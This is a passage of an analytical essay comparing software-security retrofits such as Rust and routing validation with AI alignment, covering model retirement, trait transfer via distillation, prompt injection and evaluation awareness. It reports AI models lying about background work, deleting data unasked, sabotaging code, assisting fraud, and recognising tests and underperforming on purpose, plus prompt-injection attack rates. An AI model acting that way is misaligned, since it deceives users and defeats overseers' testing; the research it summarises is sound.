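The switch to Rust also seems to have made programmers faster, which is unusual for a security measure. Rust changes needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 percent less time in review. The team had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

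Google was measuring its own programme, which it had been promoting for years. To make the comparison fairer, Vander Stoep used only changes by Google's own Android programmers, many of whom write both languages. But nobody assigned the work at random, so teams may have picked Rust for projects that were easier to do well. Review times also leave out the cost of training programmers and of making Rust and C++ work together, for which Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024. According to a talk summary from AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers, the vulnerability figures for 2019 and 2022 cover only flaws of high or critical severity, and Google itself warned against treating the correlation as proof of cause. The difference in vulnerability density is too large for these doubts to overturn, but the gains in speed are less certain.

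### Why the old code could stay

It may seem odd that flaws became so much rarer while most of the code was still C and C++. The explanation is that people keep finding and fixing flaws in old code. If they find a constant share of the remaining flaws each year, the number left after *t* years is

*D*(*t*) = *D*<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

where *D*<sub>0</sub> is the number at the start and *h* is the half-life, the time in which half of them disappear. As an illustration, take 1,000 flaws and a half-life of 2.5 years. After five years, or two half-lives, 250 are left.

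Google's own figure of 2.5 years is easy to mistake for a half-life, because its article says in the same discussion that vulnerabilities have one. It is the average lifetime of a flaw in Google's simulation. A few flaws last very long and pull the average up, so under this kind of decay the half-life is shorter, at about 0.69 times the average. For a second estimate, Google relied on Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, who collected 5,914 known vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects and put the average lifetime at 1,501 days. The three cases compare as follows:

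| | Average lifetime | Half-life | Left of 1,000 flaws after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3.6 years | 2.5 years | 250 |
| Google's simulation | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 135 |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 296 |

Google claims that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The arithmetic is correct, since 1,000 divided by 296 is about 3.4 and 1,000 divided by 135 is about 7.4.

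The same arithmetic explains why earlier efforts stalled. Suppose, again as an illustration, that programmers add 400 flaws a year and that each lasts 2.5 years on average. The total settles at 1,000, because at that level people also fix 400 a year. Better search tools would lower the total, but it would level off again as long as programmers kept adding 400 flaws a year. If all new code is memory-safe, nothing replaces the flaws that people fix, and the total falls towards zero. Rewriting the old code would be a poor use of the same programmers. By Google's figures, each line they rewrote might remove only a seventh as many flaws as they would prevent by writing a line of a new feature safely, and they might break something that works.

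Some of this rests on thinner evidence than Google's account suggests. Alexopoulos and colleagues could only measure the lifetimes of flaws that somebody had found and fixed. They saw no sign that programmers were introducing fewer vulnerabilities, and the average age of the flaws fixed each year was rising by about 43 days a year. However, vulnerable code was younger on average than code in general, and in some projects the gap was growing, which they took as a hint that code matures with age. Google had earlier found directly that memory-safety bugs in Android were concentrated in recent changes, which supports the same view.

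The decay also depends on people continuing to look for flaws. Flaws in a discontinued product go unfixed, and an attacker needs only one of the 135 or 296 that remain.

### Internet routing, fifteen years on

Android has one owner, who could decide which language to use, but about 88,000 networks take part in Internet routing, and no one can order all of them to change. In the main retrofit for the Border Gateway Protocol, called origin validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks drop announcements that conflict with these records. If most networks had done this in 2008, Pakistan Telecom's claim to YouTube's addresses would not have spread far.

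Signing has gone fairly well. NANOG's *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (2024) reported that in May 2024 signed records covered more than half of the routes in IPv4, the older and still more common address format, for the first time. By February 2026, 60.3 percent of IPv4 routes had a valid record, according to *Routing security in APAC* (2026) from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific address registry. China then increased the share of its routes that were signed from 4 percent in April to 81 percent in July, as Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites a late-July count of about 67 percent worldwide, including routes in the newer address format.

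Checking routes is much less common than signing them. In February, only 26.6 percent of APNIC's measurement points were behind networks that drop routes conflicting with signed records. Research cited by Ipregistry found that 12.3 percent of networks had full protection and 36.2 percent did no checking. APNIC explains that operators sign first because signing is cheap and carries little risk, whereas a network that starts to filter may cut off legitimate traffic from its own customers. Signing can also cause outages, as when a mistake in North Korea's records took the whole country offline, though it has only four routes.

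Technical difficulty explains only part of the delay. Gouda, Fontugne and Testart (2025) found in *ru-RPKI-ready* that 47 percent of the unsigned IPv4 address blocks could get a record with minimal technical effort, and that just ten organisations could raise coverage by 7 percent. The retrofit is also useful without universal adoption. Kentik found that conflicting routes rarely reach more than a third of the Internet, because many of the largest networks reject them, which also protects the smaller networks behind them.

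A larger problem is that origin validation checks only the network listed as a route's origin. An attacker can copy the rightful network's number into the announcement and pretend to be a stop along the way. In August 2022, an attacker did this with Amazon addresses that a cryptocurrency service was using, passed every check, and stole about $235,000. APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) argues that the success of origin validation makes such attacks relatively more attractive, because the older kind is now less rewarding.

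BGPsec, standardised in 2017, checks the whole path by having each network on a route add its signature, but almost nobody uses it. RouterJockey's *ARIN CHI-NOG 13 State of Routing Security* explains that the chain of signatures breaks at the first router that does not support BGPsec, so a network that adopts it early pays for new equipment and gets very little in return. ASPA, a more modest scheme in which networks publish lists of their upstream providers, may do better. About 0.5 percent of networks had published such a list when APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) appeared, and Ipregistry puts the figure at 2.5 percent for late July.

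The fate of BGPsec suggests that a retrofit's success depends heavily on whether its first adopters gain anything. Each new piece of Rust made Android a little safer from the day it shipped, even with millions of lines of C++ around it. Origin validation falls between BGPsec and Rust in how much it benefits early adopters. AI models are more like Android in this respect, because a developer that finds a better way to align its own models can use it without waiting for competitors. Protocols that connect agents from different companies, such as MCP, are more like routing.

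### Finding bugs became cheap in 2026

Until recently, searching old code for flaws took a lot of expert time. Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster* (2026) quotes Anthropic's February report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found serious vulnerabilities, a few of them decades old, in some of the most heavily tested software in use. Anthropic was describing its own product, but people who maintain open-source software also noticed a change. AI-written bug reports used to waste their time, and anderegg.ca's *AI and software security* (2026) describes how the reports became useful surprisingly quickly. On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that finding bugs with AI used to require elaborate supporting software, but that now someone can point a coding tool at a program, ask for a crash, and more or less get one.

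Under the decay formula, making old flaws easier to find should shorten their half-life, but only if somebody also repairs them, and reports are arriving faster than maintainers can deal with them. If a project receives 30 valid reports a week and can fix 10, it has more than 1,000 unrepaired flaws after a year. Open-source projects also publish their repairs, and according to anderegg.ca, people can now have AI agents examine every patch. An attacker could use these agents to work out what a patch repairs before most users have installed it.

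AI can write repairs too, but people still have to check them. Tech Trenches' *AI finds the holes* cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders in which 43 percent of AI-generated code changes needed manual debugging after release, even though they had passed the usual tests. The survey came from Lightrun, which sells debugging tools, so the number deserves little trust. But it is plausible that the main shortage is now of engineers who can tell a good repair from a bad one.

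Some people in the security profession expect AI to remove this limit too and eventually fix everything. Saxe (2026) gives several reasons for doubt in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*. One is that nobody can tell when the work is finished. He recalls that the security researcher Halvar Flake compared the search for bugs to fishing in a murky lake, where a long wait without a bite may mean that the fish are gone or that the angler needs a net. Mathematical proof does not settle the matter either, because every proof has assumptions. A program proven harmless when given safe data can still do harm if an attacker controls a website it trusts. Many attacks also need no bug, since a self-spreading program could persuade people to give up their passwords.

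Saxe still wants defenders to fix as many flaws as they can, starting with software that many other programs rely on, so that attackers have to spend far more to find one first. He considers memory errors the easy case, since a tool can recognise an overflow without knowing what the program is for. AI should therefore help most with the memory errors that C left behind.

Some flaws are harder because the code works as written but breaks a rule that is not in the code. In Saxe's example, a hospital allows only doctors who are US citizens to see certain patient records, but the program also lets in nurse practitioners. A capable AI could notice that nurse practitioners have access, and might even guess from what it knows about other hospitals that this is wrong. But hospitals have different rules, and sometimes the managers have not yet decided on their own.

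## What frequent retraining replaces and what it leaves in place

A hospital may run the same C program for thirty years, but it is unlikely to get even three years of use from an AI model that it rents from a leading developer. This seems to favour AI, because the developer of a badly aligned model will soon replace it anyway, though how much that helps depends on what the replacement changes.

### How long a model lasts

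The main developers publish the dates on which they switch off old models. Any program that still calls a model after that date gets an error. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's *Gemini deprecations*, a Google Cloud list and, for OpenAI, the community-run tracker endoflife.date. For the Claude models, the starting date is the one in the model's name.

| Model | Start | Shutdown | Months in service |
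|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version (Google) | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, preview (Google) | November 2025 | March 2026 | under 4 |

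GPT-4 lasted unusually long. Most general-purpose models from 2025 stay available for 12 to 21 months, and specialised ones can be retired sooner. GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, lasted seven months. Companies retire models mostly for practical reasons. Anthropic does it to free computing capacity for new models, and in an email reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI cited reliability and a simpler choice of models. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice but reserves the right to give less for safety reasons.

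Developers release new models faster than they retire old ones. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6.2 in November 2026, OpenAI introduced nine new version numbers in 467 days, or one every 52 days on average. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. GPT-4 led that index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median time in the lead is about seven weeks.

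The average software vulnerability in Alexopoulos and colleagues' data lasted about four years, longer than GPT-4 was in service. A flaw that exists only in one model's weights will usually be gone sooner than that, even if nobody finds it.

OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 shows what can prevent an old model from being replaced. It was released in December 2022 and has no shutdown date, although its successors came out in January 2024. The model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search program finds texts with similar meanings by comparing their lists. Lists from different models are not comparable, so a company that has converted ten million documents would have to convert them all again before switching models. That is probably why the model is still available, and it is a small case of lock-in to one set of weights. Chat models mostly avoid this lock-in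 because their output is ordinary text, which any successor can read.

A new version is also not always a newly pretrained model. Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage, so developers have good reason to reuse a pretrained model and repeat only the post-training. They seldom say when they do this. The nine versions probably represent fewer than nine pretraining runs, and an unwanted tendency from pretraining could survive several releases.

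### Weights, recipe, paradigm and product

Weights are only one of the places where a flaw can sit. Above them is the training recipe, meaning the particular data, rewards and sequence of steps that a developer uses. Many different recipes belong to the same AI paradigm, and around the models are the products and institutions that depend on them. The assistant that answers a company's email could have a flaw in any of these layers:

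| Layer | Example of a flaw | How long it is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | By an accident of training, this model misreads complaints written in Portuguese | Until the company changes models, usually within two years |
| Recipe | The developer rewards models for closing requests quickly, so they cut corners | Until the developer notices the cause and changes the reward |
| Paradigm | The model cannot reliably tell its owner's orders from text in an incoming message | Unknown; every generation so far has had it |
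| Products and institutions | The company lets the assistant read its entire customer list | Until the company changes the permission, whatever model it uses |

Retraining is certain to replace only the weights.

Training recipes can change quickly when developers gain from the change. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. By the end of March 2025 Google held the record with a reasoning model. This major change had spread to a competitor in about six months without needing a committee's agreement.

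That change raised scores, however. A training recipe that made models more honest without changing their ability would spread more slowly, since a rival could ignore it without falling behind. And a reward with a bad side effect can stay in use for many model generations if nobody traces the effect to the reward.

The training paradigm has lasted longer than any specific recipe. By about 2022, developers had settled on pretraining followed by training with human preferences, and they used this approach for every chat model in the table of dates. Reasoning training added a stage but didn't replace the others.

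Products last in a different way, because people can replace the model inside them. Make, which lets customers link applications into automatic workflows, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 would fail after that date. Customers had to select a supported model in each affected module. A bad model is therefore easy to remove, but the rest of the workflow stays, so the next model gets any permissions that were too broad from the beginning.

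Developers sometimes remove parts of this layer. OpenAI is closing Agent Builder, its tool for assembling AI agents, and from January 2027 its self-service customers can no longer create fine-tuned models, which are models trained further on a customer's own data. Existing fine-tuned models will shut down when the underlying model does. These shutdowns inconvenience customers who built on the fine-tuned models, but they also prevent an installed base of old weights from forming.

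### Copies that no developer can recall

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. It can switch off GPT-5, which runs on servers it controls, but not gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and run on their own machines for as long as they like. The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains that users of ChatGPT or Claude send text to a model on someone else's servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights themselves.

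Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, but also objects that they make gatekeeping impossible. Both points follow from users' control over their own copies. If researchers find that an open-weight model behaves badly, its developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to adopt it. Owners of old Android phones are in a somewhat similar position, but most of them would install a security update if they could get one, while some users of an open-weight model prefer the old version because it lacks a safeguard.

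Old misaligned models that remain available are usually a limited danger. Most people switch to better models when they appear, so probably fewer copies of any one old model stay in use, and an old model is usually too weak to do much harm by itself. But the most capable open-weight models that anyone can run only get better over time. If one capable of serious harm turned out to be misaligned, frequently retraining other models would not remove it.

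Permanent copies also have a benefit, because researchers can keep using them in their studies. Anthropic lists the loss of access for ongoing research among the downsides of retiring a model. It keeps the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again some day, but unlike with permanent copies, it can decide who runs them.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A new model may also inherit something from an old one that helped train it. Developers often train models on text written by other models. They call this distillation when the aim is to copy a model's abilities, and they call the older model the teacher and the newer one the student. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from data that do not mention the trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

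Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open-weight models. For one of its versions, the procedure was roughly this:

1. They instructed a model to love wolves and then asked it to continue random-looking sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
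3. They trained a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about wolves.
4. They asked this student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in up to 50.4 percent after training only on numbers. The figure reached 97.9 percent in a variant where both training and testing began with an instruction identifying the model as ChatGPT.

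The likely explanation is that the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher picks. The student learns to imitate these choices, and one way to do so is to adjust weights that also affect its liking for wolves. A person reading the list of numbers would see no sign of this.

A taste for wolves is harmless, but *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists misalignment among the traits that a student can inherit this way from a teacher with the same starting weights. Filtering the data by content seems to be a poor defence. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from ordinary sentences that a teacher had paraphrased. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to that preference and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards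 Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, cite an earlier finding that no tested filter could reliably detect or remove such a bias, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their own method can often identify the topic of the bias, but it works much better if the defender knows which model was the teacher.

Nief and colleagues nonetheless doubt that subliminal learning is a dependable way for traits to spread. Like most such experiments, theirs used LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights *W*<sub>0</sub> alone and adds a correction to them:

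*W* = *W*<sub>0</sub> + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, *r* is their width, called the rank, and *α* sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32, weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on context, falling in one student from 50.4 percent with its usual opening instruction to 12.9 percent without one.

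So a developer that trains all of a model's weights might face little risk. But Cloud and colleagues had found strong and consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its customers' fine-tuning works. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this.

Whether traits pass between different models matters even more for turnover, because a new generation often starts from newly pretrained weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds transfer noisier across model families, though more data from the teacher can bring out traits that a small sample would not. Tang and Anand (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning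 persisted when teacher and student differed in starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, but its strength could change greatly when they swapped roles.

Some evidence on repeated copying comes from an earlier experiment described in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). Each round of training started again from the original model and used data from the round before. The seven traits tested mostly faded or held steady. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a developer would probably notice.

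On this evidence, an unwanted trait could well survive one change of models, especially when the developer reuses the same pretrained weights, but it is unlikely to survive ten at full strength. Defences are improving too. Egan and colleagues train students on several different datasets from one teacher and look for the change in weights that all the students share. They can then identify the trait, or subtract it, without knowing in advance what it is. So far they have shown this only for animal preferences.

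### Prompt injection returns with each generation

In the earlier example, an outsider hid an order in a message to the email assistant. This attack is called prompt injection. It exploits a security flaw rather than misalignment, but it is relevant to retraining because models with new weights are still vulnerable to it.

A language model receives one long sequence of tokens containing its developer's instructions, its user's request and any documents it has to read. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give some parts priority over others. But the markers are also tokens, and the model processes a sentence in a document with the same calculation it uses for a sentence from its developer or user.

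The telephone network once had a comparable flaw. It sent its control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so people with the right whistle could make free calls until the telephone companies moved the signals to a separate channel. Database programmers can similarly send a command and a customer's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has an equally clean separation for language models, partly because users want them to act on what they read, as when someone asks an assistant to follow the steps in an attached manual.

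Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried 847 such attacks on seven models from 2023. Without special defences, 73.2 percent of the attacks succeeded, ranging from 61.4 percent for Claude 2.1 to 82.3 percent for Mistral 7B. Filtering the documents reduced the overall rate to 41 percent, clearer boundaries and warnings in the prompt reduced it to 23.4 percent, and checking the answers before release reduced it to 8.7 percent. These retrofits also stopped or flagged 5.7 percent of harmless material and reduced the models' ordinary performance by about 6 percent. The 8.7 percent figure is probably optimistic, because the attacks were fixed in advance and real attackers adapt.

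Four of those seven models ran on their developers' servers, and all four are now retired, but the flaw remains. When Google let Gemini 3.5 Flash operate browsers and desktop computers in June 2026, its changelog, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), listed "advanced prompt injection detection" among the features. Google would have little reason to add a detector if the model could be trusted to ignore injected instructions on its own.

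The paradigm may still allow a better solution. People also take in orders and information through the same eyes and ears, yet few would empty their employer's bank account because a stranger's letter told them to. Training may eventually make models equally careful. But even a low failure rate leaves a risk when attackers can automate their attempts. If one attack in a thousand works, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

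### The cost of starting again

A company that keeps changing models loses part of the benefit that code gains with age. In the earlier illustration, a program starts with 1,000 flaws that have a half-life of 2.5 years, so 250 are left after five. Suppose an AI product also starts with 1,000 flaws and its developer fixes them at the same rate, but every year a new model replaces the old one and brings 1,000 flaws of its own. The number of flaws falls to 758 by the end of each year, then returns to 1,000.

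The product would match the old program only if each new model started with about 24 percent fewer flaws than the one before, which would mean carrying over every repair and adding no new flaws. Developers do carry over some of their work, for instance by recording past failures and testing each new model on them. It is hard to know how much carries over, because nobody publishes flaw counts for models like those Google has for Android. But Anthropic and OpenAI both advise customers to test a replacement on their own tasks before switching, which suggests that some of it doesn't.

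This arithmetic depends on counting flaws as separate items, which suits bugs better than aims. Replacing models often also limits how much anyone can learn from a model's record. Suppose a model has a dangerous habit that appears on average once in ten years of normal use. Over 14 months in service, the chance of seeing it is about 11 percent. The developer may then retire the model without ever seeing the habit and reuse the training method that produced it.

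### Is the paradigm locked in?

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best. Neural networks were her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary mathematics by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the huge number of simple multiplications that large networks need. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later a team based at Stanford trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips designed for video games.

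The lottery now favours neural networks. Chip makers design for matrix multiplication, programmers have written the standard tools for it, and developers have filled data centres with these chips. An approach that needed many small decisions in sequence would run slowly on this equipment, so its early results would look worse than they should. This resembles the process David described for typewriters, with chips in place of trained typists.

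But these investments give the present paradigm only limited protection, because the same chips can run almost any large neural network, whatever its training objective. A developer that switched from text prediction to another objective could keep most of its hardware and much of its software. Hooker's argument therefore gives more reason to expect AI to keep using large neural networks than to keep using pretraining followed by rewards.

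Skills and habits could also cause lock-in. In 2019 a contributor to an online forum for alignment researchers asked whether any choices in AI research would matter for decades and could have been changed by a small, farsighted group. The contributor suggested two examples, calling both weak. One was that nearly everyone in the field programs in Python, which catches fewer errors before a program runs than some stricter languages do. The other was that reinforcement learning researchers usually wrote the reward by hand, although it is very hard to write one that captures what people want. The contributor worried that researchers would get used to makeshift rewards, that textbooks would teach the tricks, and that safer methods, such as learning the reward from people's judgements, would come to seem exotic.

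By 2022 developers of language models were routinely using rewards learned from human judgements. The contributor was about right in expecting researchers to move to that method quickly if someone clearly showed that it worked better. But with the reasoning models of 2024, rewards based on automatic checks became important again, and so did the old problem of models that pass the check without doing the work. Developers returned to such rewards mainly because they cost little to run and work well for mathematics and programming, rather than out of habit. So the field has changed its methods easily in both directions, mostly in pursuit of more capable models.

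It is therefore hard to say that the AI paradigm is locked in, at least in the way C was. Safer designs than C existed, but people stayed with C because switching cost too much. Nobody has yet demonstrated a safer AI paradigm that can do the same work. Until somebody does, it will be hard to tell whether developers are unable to leave the current paradigm or just have no good reason to.

### Could anyone steer towards a safer one?

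Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks a safer paradigm is possible. In 2025 he and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories that might account for the data, and another would use these theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat each sentence in its training text as something somebody wrote, which may be false, rather than learn to imitate the writer. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. In 2026 Scientist AI was still a research programme, far from replacing commercial models.

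Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is sceptical of plans to move the field away from generative models and agents. He thinks a paradigm that is both quite different and safer would be very hard to make competitive, and other ways of reducing the danger seem more achievable to him. He does not assume that the most powerful systems will come from just extending today's methods.

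Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, extended this doubt to technology in general. He argued that when a profitable technology does harm, people can reduce the harm, add safeguards or restrict the technology. In his view, deliberately developing a slightly less competitive substitute is usually a worse use of effort, because people overestimate their influence over the course of technology. Plastic billiard balls spared some elephants, but they replaced ivory ones mainly because they were cheaper.

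Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, offered solar power as a counterexample. He said that solar and wind had come to supply a large share of energy, and that renewable sources had reached about 40 percent in the European Union. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that this was a share of electricity and that solar provided only about 2 percent of the world's total energy. He also doubted that deliberate policy deserved most of the credit for solar power's progress.

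Their figures are compatible because they measure different things. Habryka seems to have the better case about where the credit belongs. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the world's total production has doubled, and for decades subsidies created much of the demand behind those doublings. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90 percent. Ordinary demand would probably have lowered the price as much, but much later.

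Arthur's example of two techniques with different payoffs shows why timing matters. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. Someone who wants B to win has to pay each early adopter the difference. If nobody has adopted either technique, the first payment is 6, the second is 5.7, and so on until B has 20 adopters and the payments can stop. The total is 63. If 90 people already use A, its payoff has risen to 19, so the first payment is 15 and the total is 382.5, about six times as much.

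This is the best reason for trying to steer AI early, if it can be steered at all. It assumes that whoever pays knows how good B will become. Supporters of solar power roughly knew this, because anyone could measure a panel's output and see that it burned no coal. A developer that switched to a supposedly safer way of building AI would lose some performance immediately and have no comparable measurement to show that it had gained any safety.

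Bengio and his colleagues also propose a use for Scientist AI that would avoid much of this competition. It could be a guardrail for an ordinary agent, estimating the probability that a planned action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. A developer could then adopt Scientist AI without giving up the agent. Used this way, Scientist AI would itself be a form of bolt-on alignment, even though it comes from a different paradigm.

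## How hidden software flaws and hidden misalignment are found

Software flaws often stay hidden for years, yet people still find many of them, and the same may be true of hidden alignment failures. However, nobody can measure a model's alignment as directly as an engineer can measure a solar panel's output, and some people fear that a serious alignment failure may be unobservable until it does harm. If so, aligning a model late would be much harder than retrofitting security, because developers could not repair the failure before it did harm.

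### How long software flaws stay hidden

The vulnerabilities that Alexopoulos and colleagues studied lasted 1,501 days on average before someone fixed them. If flaws are fixed at a constant rate, about 9 percent remain after ten years and about 0.2 percent after 25. Shellshock is a rare example of a flaw that lasted that long. It was in Bash, a program that carries out typed commands on most Linux machines, and it let outsiders run their own commands on many web servers. The flaw dated from 1989, and Bash's maintainers learned of it in 2014.

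Sometimes other people know about a flaw long before the software's owners do. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied more than 200 ways of attacking software, which a private group had discovered and kept secret. On average, the flaws became public 6.9 years after the group discovered them, and a quarter stayed secret for more than nine years.

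Heartbleed, probably the most famous software flaw, was younger. It was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. A visitor's computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short message and stating its length, and the server would send the message back. If someone sent one letter but said the message was 65,000 letters long, the server returned the letter followed by about 65,000 bytes of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords. OpenSSL is written in C, and it lacked the same length check as the program with the 16-byte buffer, except that the server read too much instead of writing too much. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw about two years later.

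Heartbleed was easy to confirm once somebody suspected it. The code was public, and a programmer could see that it never compared a message's stated length with its real length. Anyone could also confirm the flaw by sending a test server a message that overstated its length. The standard for these messages required servers to discard any message whose stated length was too large, so nobody could argue that OpenSSL was working as intended.

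Suppose a company suspects that its email assistant gives larger refunds to customers who flatter it. Nobody can check this by reading the weights. The developer can reproduce the behaviour, at least statistically, by sending the assistant 5,000 complaints, each with and without flattery. But the company may never have written down whether polite customers can get slightly larger refunds, so even a clear result might not settle whether the assistant did anything wrong.

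### Three obstacles that software shares

Developers write rules for their models, such as OpenAI's long Model Spec, but no set of rules can cover every situation. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described some of the failures that OpenAI found in ChatGPT conversations. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and admitted hours later that it could not do such work, which plainly broke the rule against lying. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro that would delete certain data, and the assistant's code deleted whole rows without asking first. Sheahan rated that a minor violation. An assistant that ended eight replies in a row with the same offer to continue was a borderline case. Rules for software can also be incomplete, as in Saxe's example of the hospital whose managers had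 not decided who could read which records.

A second obstacle is that a model's behaviour depends heavily on context. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that short tests can miss what happens when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested leading models as agents in detailed scenarios and saw them sabotage code and assist fraud, among other failures. During limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods, OpenAI found behaviour that its existing evaluations "had not captured" (quoted by thezvi), and paused the model.

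Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 times. At ten million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day, and the calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use. Many software flaws are also triggered rarely. Heartbleed, for example, did nothing unless somebody sent a message with a false length. With software, though, a programmer can look for the missing check in the code without guessing which message will trigger the flaw.

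The third obstacle is that a model's internals are hard to interpret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compares studying them to neuroscience. He writes that researchers can find small mechanisms but cannot describe the behaviour of the whole in a way that people can fully understand. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes this to AI being "grown more than designed". Companies often sell software without its source code, leaving analysts with only the processor instructions, which are also hard to read. But analysts can look up what each instruction means, whereas a single weight has no fixed meaning.

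These three obstacles make misalignment harder to find than most software flaws, but the difference is mainly one of degree. More testing, better written rules and better tools for studying weights would all help. A fourth obstacle, however, can make more testing misleading.

### A model that recognises the test

Ordinary software flaws work the same way whether or not anyone is looking for them. Heartbleed, for example, worked the same way in a laboratory as on a bank's website. But a model may detect that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and act differently.

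The closest equivalent in computer security is malicious software that detects when it is being analysed. Analysts usually run a suspicious program inside a virtual machine to see what it does. Some programs therefore check for signs of a virtual machine first, such as the names it gives its hardware or a mouse that never moves, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

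When a programmer has written code to detect tests, an investigator can find that code, remove it and see what the program does without it. A model learns what tests look like from its training data, without anyone writing a check, and may respond to many small clues at once. This can distort test results even if the model has no secret aim. For example, a model that has learned to be especially careful with strange moral dilemmas will do well on tests full of them, and its developer may overestimate how careful it is with ordinary email.

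In a 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues asked AI models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given a random test and a random real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. The study is more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at this.

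Recognising tests does not by itself change how a model behaves in them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, examined this with OpenAI in September 2025. They were studying a training method in which a model reads rules against deception and reasons about them before it acts. They tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly, in more than 180 simulated settings. In one, the model came across a document saying its developers would not release it if it scored too well on a chemistry test.

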